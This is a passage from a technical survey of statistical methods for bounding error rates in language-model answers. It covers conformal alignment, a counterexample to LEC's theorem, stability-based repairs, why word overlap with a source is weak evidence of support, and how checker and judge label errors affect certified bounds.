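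Wang and colleagues add that a claim counts as "true" here if an ideal judge of entailment would find that a reference text entails it. Gui and colleagues object that deleting claims can make responses vague, and they prefer to leave each output intact and decide only whether to trust it.

### Choosing trustworthy answers from a batch

Gui and colleagues' method, Conformal Alignment, selects outputs from a batch awaiting approval, such as a day's computer-written X-ray reports. It bounds the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad outputs among those selected. If the method selects nothing, the share counts as zero.

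The first step gives each new output a *p-value*, a number that is small when a bad output would rarely score so high:

p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (number of calibration outputs + 1)

For any threshold t chosen in advance, the rank argument implies that the chance that an output both is bad and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t.

The second step uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995), a standard method for running many tests at once. It sorts the m p-values in the batch, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and selects the k outputs with the smallest p-values. A p-value limit of t lets through at most about mt bad outputs on average. If k outputs pass, the expected share of bad ones is therefore at most about mt/k, which the procedure keeps at or below α.

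Suppose a batch has five outputs, with p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.40. With α = 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The fourth p-value is the last one at or below its limit, so the procedure selects the first four outputs, including the third, even though 0.07 is above 0.06. Whether the system releases an answer can therefore depend on the other answers in the batch.

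In a large batch with many selections, the share of bad outputs among those selected is usually close to the accepted-answer error rate. In small batches, the two can differ widely because a batch with no selections counts as having a share of zero. For example, if a procedure selects nothing from nine out of ten batches and half of its selections from the tenth are bad, the false discovery rate is 5%, but half of all the selected outputs are bad.

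In a batch of one, the false discovery rate is the probability of releasing a bad output, which is the joint error rate. Conformal Alignment's selection rule then reduces to p ≤ α, the same rule as conformal abstention, so a chatbot that has to handle each query as it arrives would get no stronger guarantee from Conformal Alignment.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions in batches of 500, using the language models OPT (2022) and Llama 2 (2023). They used 70% of the labelled examples to train a predictor of whether an answer was right and the rest for calibration. Over 500 repetitions, the average share of wrong answers among those selected stayed within the target. With a 5% target, the method selected about half of Llama 2's right answers but almost none of those from OPT, the weaker model. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for good results.

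Conformal Alignment was also compared with a hand-set rule that treats the model's own estimate of being right as a calibrated probability and releases an answer when that estimate is at least 1 − α. The rule exceeded the error target because the models were overconfident, yet it still released fewer of the right answers than Conformal Alignment did.

### Why the accepted-answer error rate is harder to bound

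Making a cutoff stricter can raise the error rate among accepted answers if it removes mostly right answers, as an earlier example showed. The proof of conformal risk control therefore fails at its last step, which requires that a stricter cutoff never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the procedure can then miss its target by constructing losses whose expected value comes as close as one likes to the maximum.

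Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, try to get around this by removing the division. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published their method in 2026. Write *error* = 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *accepted* = 1 for a released answer and 0 for a withheld one. The accepted-answer error rate is the average of error × accepted divided by the average of accepted. As long as the system accepts some answers, the rate is at most α exactly when

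E[(error − α) × accepted] ≤ 0

where E stands for the average over queries. Each right accepted answer contributes −α, each wrong one contributes 1 − α, and a withheld answer contributes nothing.

LEC sorts the calibration answers from most to least trusted, adds up these contributions, and uses the last position at which the total is −1 or lower. This is the same as requiring (errors + 1) / accepted answers ≤ α, so the rule adds one imaginary error. With α = 20%, a right answer lowers the total by 0.2 and a wrong one raises it by 0.8:

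| Position | Answer | Running total | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | all right | −0.2 to −0.8 | no |
| 5 | right | −1.0 | yes |
| 6 | wrong | −0.2 | no |
| 7–9 | all right | −0.4 to −0.8 | no |
| 10 | right | −1.0 | yes |
| 11 | right | −1.2 | yes |
| 12 | wrong | −0.4 | no |
| 13 | wrong | +0.4 | no |

If no later position qualifies, LEC puts the cutoff at the 11th answer, with one error among the 11 accepted. The scan must check every position because the condition can fail at one position and hold again at a later one.

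The rule is much easier to satisfy than an exact test. With a 5% target and no errors, it needs 20 accepted calibration answers, while an exact test at 95% confidence needs 59. The LEC paper states a theorem that, assuming only exchangeability, the error rate among accepted answers is still at most α when averaged over calibration sets and new queries.

### A counterexample to LEC

The theorem is false. Wang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on LEC, proved this with an example simple enough to calculate exactly. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with lower scores more trusted, and whether an answer is right depends only on its score:

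| Score | Share of queries | Answers | Accepted-answer error rate with the cutoff at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | right | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% | wrong | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40% | right | 16.7% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | wrong | 50% |

With a 20% target, a cutoff is safe up to 0.125 and from 0.5 to 0.625. At all other cutoffs, the true error rate is above 20%. LEC calibrates on 25 independent draws, which may by chance include few answers from the bands where every answer is wrong. The scan can then stop at an unsafe cutoff.

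Wang and colleagues went through all 3,276 ways 25 answers can fall into the four bands. LEC withholds every answer for 54% of calibration sets. Over all calibration sets, it accepts 26% of queries on average, and 20.8% of the accepted answers are wrong. That error rate is 25.0% when using the formula printed in the LEC paper instead of its algorithm.

The mistake in the proof is to treat the new query as interchangeable with the calibration queries after the cutoff has been chosen. The cutoff was chosen using the calibration answers' labels but not the new answer's, so the total looks better on the calibration answers than it will on new ones. Conformal risk control has the same imbalance, but there a stricter cutoff always compensates for it.

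Wang and colleagues found this small excess of 0.8 percentage points after examining 33 combinations of score distribution and sample size. It shows that the theorem fails, but not how badly LEC performs on real questions. They also ran LEC on three question-answering datasets with four Qwen models and five target error rates. Over 100 random splits, the error rate was above the target in 21 of the 60 combinations, mostly by a small amount. In four, variation between splits would not explain the excess. The largest errors came where LEC accepted very few answers. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 2.6% of questions and got 7.3% of those wrong.

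### Attempts at a repair

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one safe approach, which is to replace each case's loss with its maximum over all stricter cutoffs. The new loss never rises as the cutoff gets stricter, so the theorem applies again. For the accepted-answer error rate, however, right answers can then no longer lower the total. A strict enough cutoff withholds any given answer and makes its loss 0, so the maximum is never negative. The total therefore cannot fall below 0, and no cutoff can pass once the procedure adds its allowance for the new case.

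*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, by Lin and Dong, applies the same idea to the running total instead of to each answer. A cutoff passes only if the average contribution plus a small safety correction is at or below zero at that cutoff and every stricter one. The method guarantees the target only as the calibration set grows without limit. With a 15% target and 1,000 calibration examples, Lin and Dong report average error rates of 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones. The rate exceeded the target in 13% of the random splits for conversational questions and 8% for medical ones.

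These figures are hard to reconcile with the rule as printed. The strictest cutoff accepts one answer, which can lower the total by at most 0.15, while the correction adds about 0.85. The rule would therefore release nothing unless at least six answers tied for the top score. The results also conflict with each other. LEC and a version of Lin and Dong's rule without the requirement on stricter cutoffs need similar totals, −1 and about −0.85, yet on the conversational questions LEC exceeded the target in about 26% of splits and the other version in 65%.

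*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains more generally when such methods work. The guarantee depends on *stability*, meaning how much the loss changes when one example is added to or removed from the calibration data. If a procedure that could see all n + 1 cases would have an expected loss of at most α − β, and leaving out one case raises the expected loss by at most β, then the real procedure, which sees only n, meets the target α. Conformal risk control with a one-directional loss is the case where β = 0.

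For accepted answers, stability depends on how many places the cutoff moves along the sorted scores when one calibration answer is removed. Let K be the largest such move. Angelopoulos bounds the excess over the target by

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration answers, a 5% target and an average K of 5, this is about one percentage point. If the score ranks answers well, the observed error rate crosses the target once and K is small. If the rate hovers around the target, removing one answer can change the cutoff a lot.

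Angelopoulos states this as a limit on the accepted-answer error rate, but Wang and colleagues point out that the argument supports only α + β/r, where r is the acceptance rate. If the system accepts 20% of queries, a β of one percentage point adds about five points, and the bound rises from 6% to 10%. E[K] is also unknown. Angelopoulos suggests estimating it by resampling the calibration data, but this has no general finite-sample guarantee. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, do not need stability because they fix a list of cutoffs in advance and bound the error for the whole list, which usually requires a larger allowance.

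Wang and colleagues' own repair, *stability-compensated linear expectation control*, starts from a cutoff that is already safe and loosens it by a limited amount:

1. On one set of labelled answers, find an *anchor*, a strict cutoff that meets the target with room to spare. The spare room, or margin, is the anchor's acceptance rate multiplied by the difference between α and its error rate. An anchor that accepts 60% of queries with 5% errors has a margin of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 at a 20% target. The method uses a lower confidence limit on this margin.
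2. Calculate h, the number of places by which the cutoff may move beyond the anchor.
3. On fresh calibration answers, scan the anchor and the next h positions, and use the loosest cutoff that meets the condition on the running total.

The first of two versions sets h by bounding stability and requires the total to be far enough below zero to cover any jump in the cutoff. The second, direct version has a shorter argument and accepts at least as many answers as the first for targets up to a third. A new query has at most an h/(n + 1) chance of falling among the h places after the anchor, by the rank argument. Even if every answer there is wrong, each adds only 1 − α to the total. The margin covers this if (1 − α)h is at most about (n + 1) times the margin. In one run with 2,738 calibration answers, a 20% target and a margin of 0.0806, h was 275.

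### The guarantees compared

Unless noted otherwise, the guarantee for every method in this table except Learn then Test, the testing method from the previous section, holds on average over possible draws of the calibration set that determines the final cutoff.

| Method | What it bounds | Average or high-probability | How it counts an empty or withheld output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | chance that the set misses the correct answer | average | an empty set is a miss |
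| Conformal abstention | joint error rate | average, with high-probability variants | no error |
| Conformal factuality | chance that any false claim remains in the answer | average | an empty answer is true |
| Conformal Alignment | expected share of bad outputs in a selected batch | average | an empty selection has a share of zero |
| LEC | accepted-answer error rate | average, but the theorem is false | leaves it out of the rate |
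| Lin and Dong's method | accepted-answer error rate | average, in the limit of unlimited calibration data | leaves it out of the rate |
| Stability-compensated control | accepted-answer error rate | average over final calibration sets, with confidence 1 − δ in the anchor's margin | leaves it out of the rate |
| Learn then Test | accepted-answer error rate of the chosen cutoff | high-probability | leaves it out of the rate |

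Only split conformal prediction counts an empty output as a failure. The next three methods count it as a success, so a system can meet their targets by outputting very little. The last four exclude withheld answers from the error rate, so abstaining more often doesn't by itself improve that rate.

Stability-compensated control guarantees that the error rate, averaged over final calibration sets and new queries, is at most α with confidence 1 − δ over the data used to find the anchor.

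### How many answers the repaired method accepts

Wang and colleagues compared the direct version of their repair with Learn then Test, using 100 random splits and δ = 5%. For Learn then Test, they took 20 cutoffs from separate data and applied exact binomial tests with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows results at a 20% target, where both methods used the same number of labels.

| Dataset and model | Wrong with no abstention | Repaired method: accepted | Wrong among accepted | Learn then Test: accepted | Wrong among accepted |
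|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.6% | 67.2% | 8.0% | 94.9% | 17.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 21.9% | 60.7% | 8.8% | 88.2% | 17.7% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-32B | 18.9% | 70.6% | 8.5% | 96.8% | 17.5% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 0.4% | 12.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.0% | 39.0% | 10.4% | 57.7% | 16.9% |
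| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 30.4% | 15.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 50.0% | 23.3% | 9.1% | 34.4% | 15.8% |

On CommonsenseQA, moving beyond the anchor raised the acceptance rate by 6 to 10 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-32B, the acceptance rate rose from 67.3% to 77.5%, and the error rate among accepted answers from 5.4% to 7.8%. About 23% of the added answers were wrong, which is above the 20% target, but the anchor's error rate was low enough to keep the overall rate under the target. Three of the four models would have met the target by answering every question, yet the repaired method still withheld 22% to 33% of their answers.

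On TriviaQA, the method withheld almost all answers from two of the models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it found a usable anchor in only 2 of 100 splits. The stability-based version released no answers from any of the four models. The models were wrong much more often on TriviaQA than on CommonsenseQA, so fewer answers were safe to accept and the anchor's margin was very small. For Qwen2.5-32B, the typical margin was 0.016, compared with 0.082 on CommonsenseQA, and the cutoff could move 45 places instead of 279. Poor ranking doesn't explain the withheld answers, since AUROC was similar on both datasets, at 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.80 to 0.85 on CommonsenseQA.

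Learn then Test accepted more answers than the repaired method in 51 of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and target, and fewer in 6. Neither method accepted any answers in the other 3. A version of Learn then Test with less than half as many labels gave the same counts. Both methods stayed within the 20% error target in the table, so the repaired method's lower error rates are no advantage to a developer willing to accept 20%.

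The two methods provide different guarantees, so the comparison does not show which would be more efficient at providing the same one. Learn then Test covers the specific cutoff a team deploys, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Learn then Test may be preferable for a fixed system. The repaired method also loses the usual advantage of conformal methods, because its margin calculation requires independent draws, as the exact tests do.

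## Does word overlap with a source show that the source supports the answer?

Exact tests and conformal methods work with any score, even a random one. Many systems that answer from documents score an answer by counting how many of its words appear in the source. A high count is weak evidence that the source supports the answer, because a false answer can reuse the source's words. A true answer can also get a low count if it is worded differently from the source.

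### Counting words

*Keyword overlap* is the share of an answer's content words that also occur in the source. Content words are the ones left after removing common words such as "the", "of" and "is". Hintsanen's citation coverage, C, is a measure of this kind.

AWS illustrates its grounding check with the source "London is the capital of UK. Tokyo is the capital of Japan." A user asks for the capital of Japan. The content words in the answer "The capital of Japan is London" are *capital*, *Japan* and *London*. All three occur in the source, so the overlap is 3/3 = 1. The right answer, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", also has an overlap of 1, so any cutoff on overlap releases both answers or withholds both.

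Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't help here, even though it takes some account of word order. "The capital of Japan is London" has five such pairs, and three of them occur in the source ("the capital", "capital of" and "of Japan"). The right answer also gets three out of five. If the model writes "London is the capital of Japan", all five pairs occur in the source, so this false answer scores higher than the true one.

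According to AWS, its own check would give the London answer a low grounding score, so that check must use more than shared words.

Negation causes the same problem. Another AWS example is a bank's price list with the line "There are no fees associated with opening a checking account." Suppose that line is the whole source, and a user asks what it costs to open an account.

| Answer | Content words found in the source | Overlap | Does the source support it? |
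|---|---|---|---|
| There are fees associated with opening a checking account | 5 of 5 | 1 | no |
| Setting up a checking account is free | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | yes |
| It's free | 0 of 1 | 0 | yes |

A cutoff of 0.7 releases the false answer and withholds both true ones. Overlap only measures whether the answer's words appear in the source, so leaving out "no" does not lower the score.

Changing one word in a long answer barely lowers its overlap with the source, even if the change makes the answer contradict the source. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, citing a textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. If an answer has 20 content words and copies all of them except "finite" from the source, its overlap is 0.95.

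### Shared words, entailment and truth

An entailment check would classify all these examples correctly, because it tests whether the answer must be true if the source is true. But the source itself may be wrong. Suppose the only source is an old leaflet with another line from AWS's example, "The monthly fee for maintaining a checking account is $10", and the bank has since raised the fee to $12. An answer of $10 would pass the check but be wrong.

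| Answer | Overlap | Entailed by the leaflet? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly fee for maintaining a checking account is $10 | 6/6 = 1 | yes | no |
| The monthly fee for maintaining a checking account is $12 | 5/6 = 0.83 | no | yes |
| Keeping a checking account costs $120 a year | 2/6 = 0.33 | yes | no |
| Keeping a checking account costs over $5 a month | 2/6 = 0.33 | yes | yes |

Most research on support checkers deals only with entailment. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) follows the usual convention of counting a true claim as unsupported if the document doesn't entail it. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) notes the reverse case, in which a sentence that faithfully repeats a wrong passage passes the check.

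One source can also entail an answer that another contradicts, as in Hintsanen's conflicting-source failures. Some entailment scores can't detect this conflict. The score in *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) uses only the best-supporting document for each sentence of the answer, so a contradiction in another document can't lower it.

Whether labellers check for entailment or truth also determines which error rate a certified cutoff bounds. Suppose they mark an answer wrong only if the source doesn't entail it, and they find 40 such answers among 1,000 accepted ones, an observed error rate of 4%. If 30 of those 40 are true, but 60 of the other 960 are false because they repeat outdated sources, then 70 of the 1,000 answers, or 7%, are false, even though a 5% bound on unsupported answers could still hold.

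### Word matching, entailment models and judges

Software that tests whether one sentence entails another may also rely on shared words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed this with HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share their vocabulary. In half of the pairs, the first sentence doesn't entail the second. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". Leading models of the time usually labeled such pairs as entailment.

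SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks an answer without a source by comparing it with other answers that the same model gives to the same prompt. (It is unrelated to the SelfCheck method for mathematics described earlier.) The researchers tried several ways of comparing the answers, including word counts, an entailment model and a prompt to a language model. The entailment model and the prompt were better than word counts at finding false sentences.

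Methods that assess meaning also do better in more recent comparisons. Bouke gave several checkers the same sentences and measured how well each ranked unsupported sentences above supported ones. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to check claims against documents, and the judge is a general language model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives each checker's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

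| Checker | RAGTruth (summaries, data descriptions, answers) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| AlignScore | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| MiniCheck | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The matching check in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* looks for the answer's values in the source, which is stricter than counting keywords. It too was tested on RAGTruth, but on whole responses instead of sentences. Its AUROC was 0.64 overall, with 0.67 on text written from structured records but only about 0.57 on summaries and question answering. Withholding the lowest-scoring half of the responses reduced the share with a hallucination from 35% to 24%.

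Word overlap with a source is some evidence of support in ordinary answers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that claims sharing more nouns with the source were less often unsupported. This is only a correlation, and language models judged which claims were supported. It is still plausible, because a model that departs from its source will often use words the source doesn't contain. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claims, keeps overlap as a check for empty evidence, plain copying and gross mismatches, but warns against using it to rank systems by faithfulness, because it doesn't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a hallucination that uses the same terminology.

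Entailment models can also be unreliable. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), their scores had essentially no correlation (−0.06) with a human annotator's ratings of unsupported claims in clinical-trial summaries, although a study with one annotator and only 51 items could have missed a moderate correlation. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 human-labelled datasets. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. On scientific claims from another dataset, SciFact, the same model scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

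*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) helps explain such gaps. The paper analyses about 24,000 worked explanations that GPT-4o-mini generated for LLM-AggreFact labels. Most relied on locating a matching passage, and few involved calculation or several steps. Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small checker with 1 billion parameters. Its most common mistake on the benchmark was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document, which happened on 5.3% of all examples.

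Trained checkers can also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a claim that the source supports in different words. Given a document that puts the boiling point of water at 212F, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected the claim that water boils at 100C, which is the same temperature.

### Error rates of current checkers

The best published systems reach a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report results for one of these systems, which they sell. It splits a claim into parts, asks commercial models questions about each part, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree. They finalized its rules on separate data, then ran it once on all 29,320 test claims. The human labels are public, so any of the models may have seen them in training.

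The table gives averages over the 11 datasets. The last column is a calculation of how many accepted claims would be unsupported if a fifth of all incoming claims were unsupported.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported among accepted, if 20% of claims are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82% | 77% | 6.5% |
| First commercial decision model alone | 89% | 67% | 8.6% |
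| Second commercial decision model alone | 88% | 66% | 8.7% |
| General frontier model alone (about a tenth of the claims) | 80% | 80% | 6.0% |

None of the four would meet a 5% target at these settings. A fifth is a high but realistic share. Hobbs and Hinson cite hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading companies when summarising a supplied document, although those rates are per summary, not per claim.

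The averages combine very different results. GauntletScore caught 91% of the unsupported claims in RAGTruth but only 33 of 57 in a set of news summaries, where a multi-sentence summary often has a single wrong detail. It wrongly rejected 29% of the supported claims from Wikipedia. In a sample of these errors, it had rejected many claims because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. AI agents reviewed that sample, and no person checked their judgments.

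Two checkers can have nearly the same balanced accuracy and still accept different numbers of unsupported claims. Do Rosario and Atef compared Jev, a cheap decision model, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, of which 40% were unsupported. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, yet Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%. As a result, 15.9% of the claims Jev accepted were unsupported, compared with 11.4% for Astra. But the reported figures imply that Astra also accepted fewer of the supported claims, about 73% compared with 82% for Jev.

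Checkers tend to struggle most when a source is on the right topic but lacks the necessary evidence. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, studied such cases with a monitor that uses an open model's internal activations to measure how far the answer has moved from the retrieved evidence. They took 400 faithful examples from each of two question sets and made three altered versions of each: one with a contradiction, one with evidence from the wrong source, and one with incomplete evidence. On biomedical questions, AUROC was above 0.99 for separating faithful answers from contradicted ones, and between 0.92 and 0.98 for separating them from answers with incomplete evidence. On questions that require combining two documents, AUROC for incomplete evidence was lower, between 0.82 and 0.86.

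Yu and colleagues report that the monitor's false positives on biomedical questions cluster in cases where the remaining snippets overlap heavily with the answer but omit the evidence for it. It's unclear whether the monitor wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected these answers, because the paper's example of a false positive is an unsupported answer that the monitor rejected, which would normally count as a correct decision. The lower AUROC for incomplete evidence doesn't depend on what the paper calls a false positive.

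Their examples also show that a supporting snippet and a contradicting one can have the same word overlap with an answer. The answer is that a therapy reduces mortality. In one snippet, the therapy "significantly reduced mortality", and in another it "had no effect on mortality". With exact matching, both snippets contain two of the answer's three content words, *therapy* and *mortality*, but not *reduces*, so the overlap is 0.67 for each.

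### A crude score can have a valid bound

A certified cutoff on word overlap is as valid as a certified cutoff on any other score, though a hand-set one can't guarantee anything. Because word overlap is a crude score, the system has to withhold more answers than it would with a better one.

To see why, let p be the share of all answers that are right, r the share of right answers that pass the cutoff, and w the share of wrong answers that pass. The error rate among accepted answers is at most α exactly when

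w/r ≤ αp / ((1 − α)(1 − p))

If 80% of answers are right and the target error rate is 5%, right answers must pass the cutoff at at least 4.75 times the rate of wrong ones. If only half the answers are right, the ratio must be at least 19. A score that separates right answers from wrong ones well can achieve this at a fairly loose cutoff, but one that separates them poorly needs a very strict cutoff, and even that may not be enough.

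Suppose a team tests two scores on 500 labelled answers, 400 right and 100 wrong. The team fixed one cutoff for each score before seeing the labels.

| Score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Upper limit on error rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 326 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 67% | 5.0% |
| Crude | 92 of 400 | 1 of 100 | 19% | 5.0% |

Both cutoffs are certified for a 5% target, but the first system answers two-thirds of its queries and the second fewer than a fifth. If we loosened the crude cutoff until it also accepted 336 answers, 280 of them might be right and 56 wrong, an error rate of 17%. If every answer copied its words from the source, as in the example of the two capitals, all the overlaps would be 1, and any cutoff would accept either every answer or none.

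Results from do Rosario and Atef show a similar trade-off with a much better score. When they counted only Jev's most confident verdicts, 2.9% of the claims it accepted were unsupported, down from 15.9%. These verdicts covered 35% of the claims, including confident rejections. The reported rates imply that Jev accepted only about 70 of the 495 claims, or 14%, and that two of those were unsupported. Certifying a 5% target with two errors takes 124 accepted answers, so even this strict setting would fail the test on a sample of this size.

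Sinha gives an extreme example of a bound that is valid but useless in practice. It bounds a different quantity, the share of hallucinated answers that the system catches. Sinha combined three scores: the answer's similarity to the whole source, the probability of entailment, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the source. A conformal method then set a cutoff meant to catch 95% of hallucinated answers, using about 600 hallucinated examples in the two larger tests and fewer in the third.

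| Test | Hallucinated answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| RAGTruth, real errors by several models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval, real errors by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The method caught close to the target share of hallucinated answers in all three tests. But on HaluEval it withheld every faithful answer and released about one in eighteen of the hallucinated ones, so every answer it released was wrong. A bound on the error rate among released answers would have ruled out this cutoff. The first test was easy because its wrong answers were taken from other questions and had little in common with the source. Real mistakes stay on topic, so their scores were close to those of faithful answers.

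No single component did much better on HaluEval. The word-level score withheld 98% of the faithful answers, and the other two withheld all of them. A stronger combination of entailment models withheld 57%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, withheld only 7%, but it caught 67% of the hallucinations because Sinha didn't calibrate it to the 95% target. Sinha estimates that the similarity-based scores would still withhold about 78% of faithful answers if they had to catch only 67% of hallucinations, so most of the judge's advantage remains when the catch rates are equal.

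### When the model repeats its mistakes

Without a source, a system often relies on agreement among repeated answers, which misses self-consistent errors like those Tan and colleagues counted. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects a system that must meet a target error rate.

They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exams (MedicalQA). Each model gave one answer for a language model to grade, and ten more with added randomness for measuring agreement. The researchers compared three scores based on entropy, where a higher value means less certainty:

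- *sequence likelihood*, which measures how improbable the model found its own wording;
- *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the ten answers spread over different meanings;
- a *semantic entropy probe*, a small classifier that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal state before it answers.

They then used logistic regression to combine each score with the output of a *correctness probe* into a single risk score. The probe is a similar classifier, but its training labels record whether the model's answer was right.

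The main problem was clearest with Qwen3-4B on trivia. Many of its answers had a semantic entropy of zero, meaning that all ten samples agreed, and these included both right and wrong answers. The correctness probe gave these answers different scores, and the wrong ones often had higher risk scores. AUROC for Qwen was 0.84 with semantic entropy, 0.89 with the probe and 0.91 with both. Adding the probe didn't help every model. For Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC was 0.88 with semantic entropy alone and 0.86 with both.

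Wrong answers at zero entropy create a minimum error rate, which Phillips and colleagues call a risk floor. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 45 of those are wrong. The strictest cutoff that releases any answers releases all 300, and 15% of them are wrong. If the error rate only rises as the cutoff loosens, no cutoff can meet a 5% target, and collecting more labels for the test would not help. On BioASQ, no cutoff on Ministral-8B's entropy scores could bring the error rate to 15% or below without withholding nearly every answer. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor.

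Phillips and colleagues also measured how far the actual error rate was from the target. For each target between 5% and 30%, they chose the loosest cutoff that kept the observed error rate on about 150 calibration questions at or below the target, then tested it on about 150 other questions. This is the uncorrected rule that Zhou and Wang found so unreliable, and Phillips and colleagues claim no guarantee for it. The table gives the gap between actual and target error rates in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

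| Entropy score | TriviaQA: alone | With probe | BioASQ: alone | With probe | MedicalQA: alone | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 19 | 6 | 28 | 16 | 55 | 53 |
| Semantic entropy | 8 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 41 | 49 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 8 | 6 | 19 | 18 | 55 | 50 |

The correctness probe reduced the average gap in seven of the nine comparisons. Both exceptions involve semantic entropy, the strongest of the three scores. On BioASQ, the average rose because Qwen's gap grew from 20 points to 39, while the average for the other three models hardly changed. On MedicalQA, the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly, and the gaps were very large with or without the probe. For some of those figures, the researchers used the model's ordinary error rate because the system accepted no answers at any target.

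These results come from small models and short questions, and larger models may repeat their mistakes more or less often. The correctness probe needs labelled answers for training as well as for setting the cutoff. In this study, training took 700 per model and question set. Semantic entropy needs no labels, but it measures only whether a model's answers agree with each other.

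## What does the bound mean if the labels are wrong?

A language model labelled the answers in Phillips and colleagues' study as right or wrong. Any labelling method makes some mistakes, and the binomial test does not correct for them. It bounds how often the same method would label future accepted answers wrong. If that method labels some wrong answers as correct, a system can meet a 5% bound while more than 5% of its accepted answers are wrong, and a larger calibration set will not reveal this.

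### Exact match, people, entailment models and judges

The easiest way to label answers is *exact match*, which counts an answer as right only if it is the same string as a reference answer. *CLEV* (2025) found that exact match severely underestimates how often models are right, but that people usually agree with it when it finds a match. Its mistakes therefore make a bound too cautious. Suppose 30 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, and exact match also fails 200 right answers because they are worded differently. The recorded error rate is 23% instead of 3%, so no number of these labels will certify a 5% target, even though the system meets it.

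Word overlap with the reference tends to make the opposite mistake of passing wrong answers, which makes the bound too low. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE, a standard overlap measure, with human labels on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. With the usual cutoff of 0.3, ROUGE missed many answers that people considered hallucinations, and the judge caught more of them.

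People can recognise a right answer when it is worded differently, but their time is expensive. An entailment model is cheaper but has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Language-model judges generally match human grading more closely. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items, and in *AMA-Bench* (2026), another judge was right on 92.67% of 300 answers.

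A judge that is wrong on 7% of answers can't by itself establish an error rate below 5%. It also matters which mistakes the judge makes. The *AMA-Bench* judge made 22 mistakes and, according to the reported scores, correctly passed 190 answers. About 10% of the answers it passed would have been wrong if all 22 mistakes had been wrong answers that it passed, and none would have been if all 22 had been right answers that it failed.

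Agreement is even less informative when most answers are right. If 95% of accepted answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, and it gives that judge a score of 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a kappa of only about 0.48 for judges that agreed with the labels 80% to 85% of the time on one benchmark. (It puts chance agreement there at one in three, which would make kappa at least 0.70, so the figures don't fit together.)

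### Selective Generation

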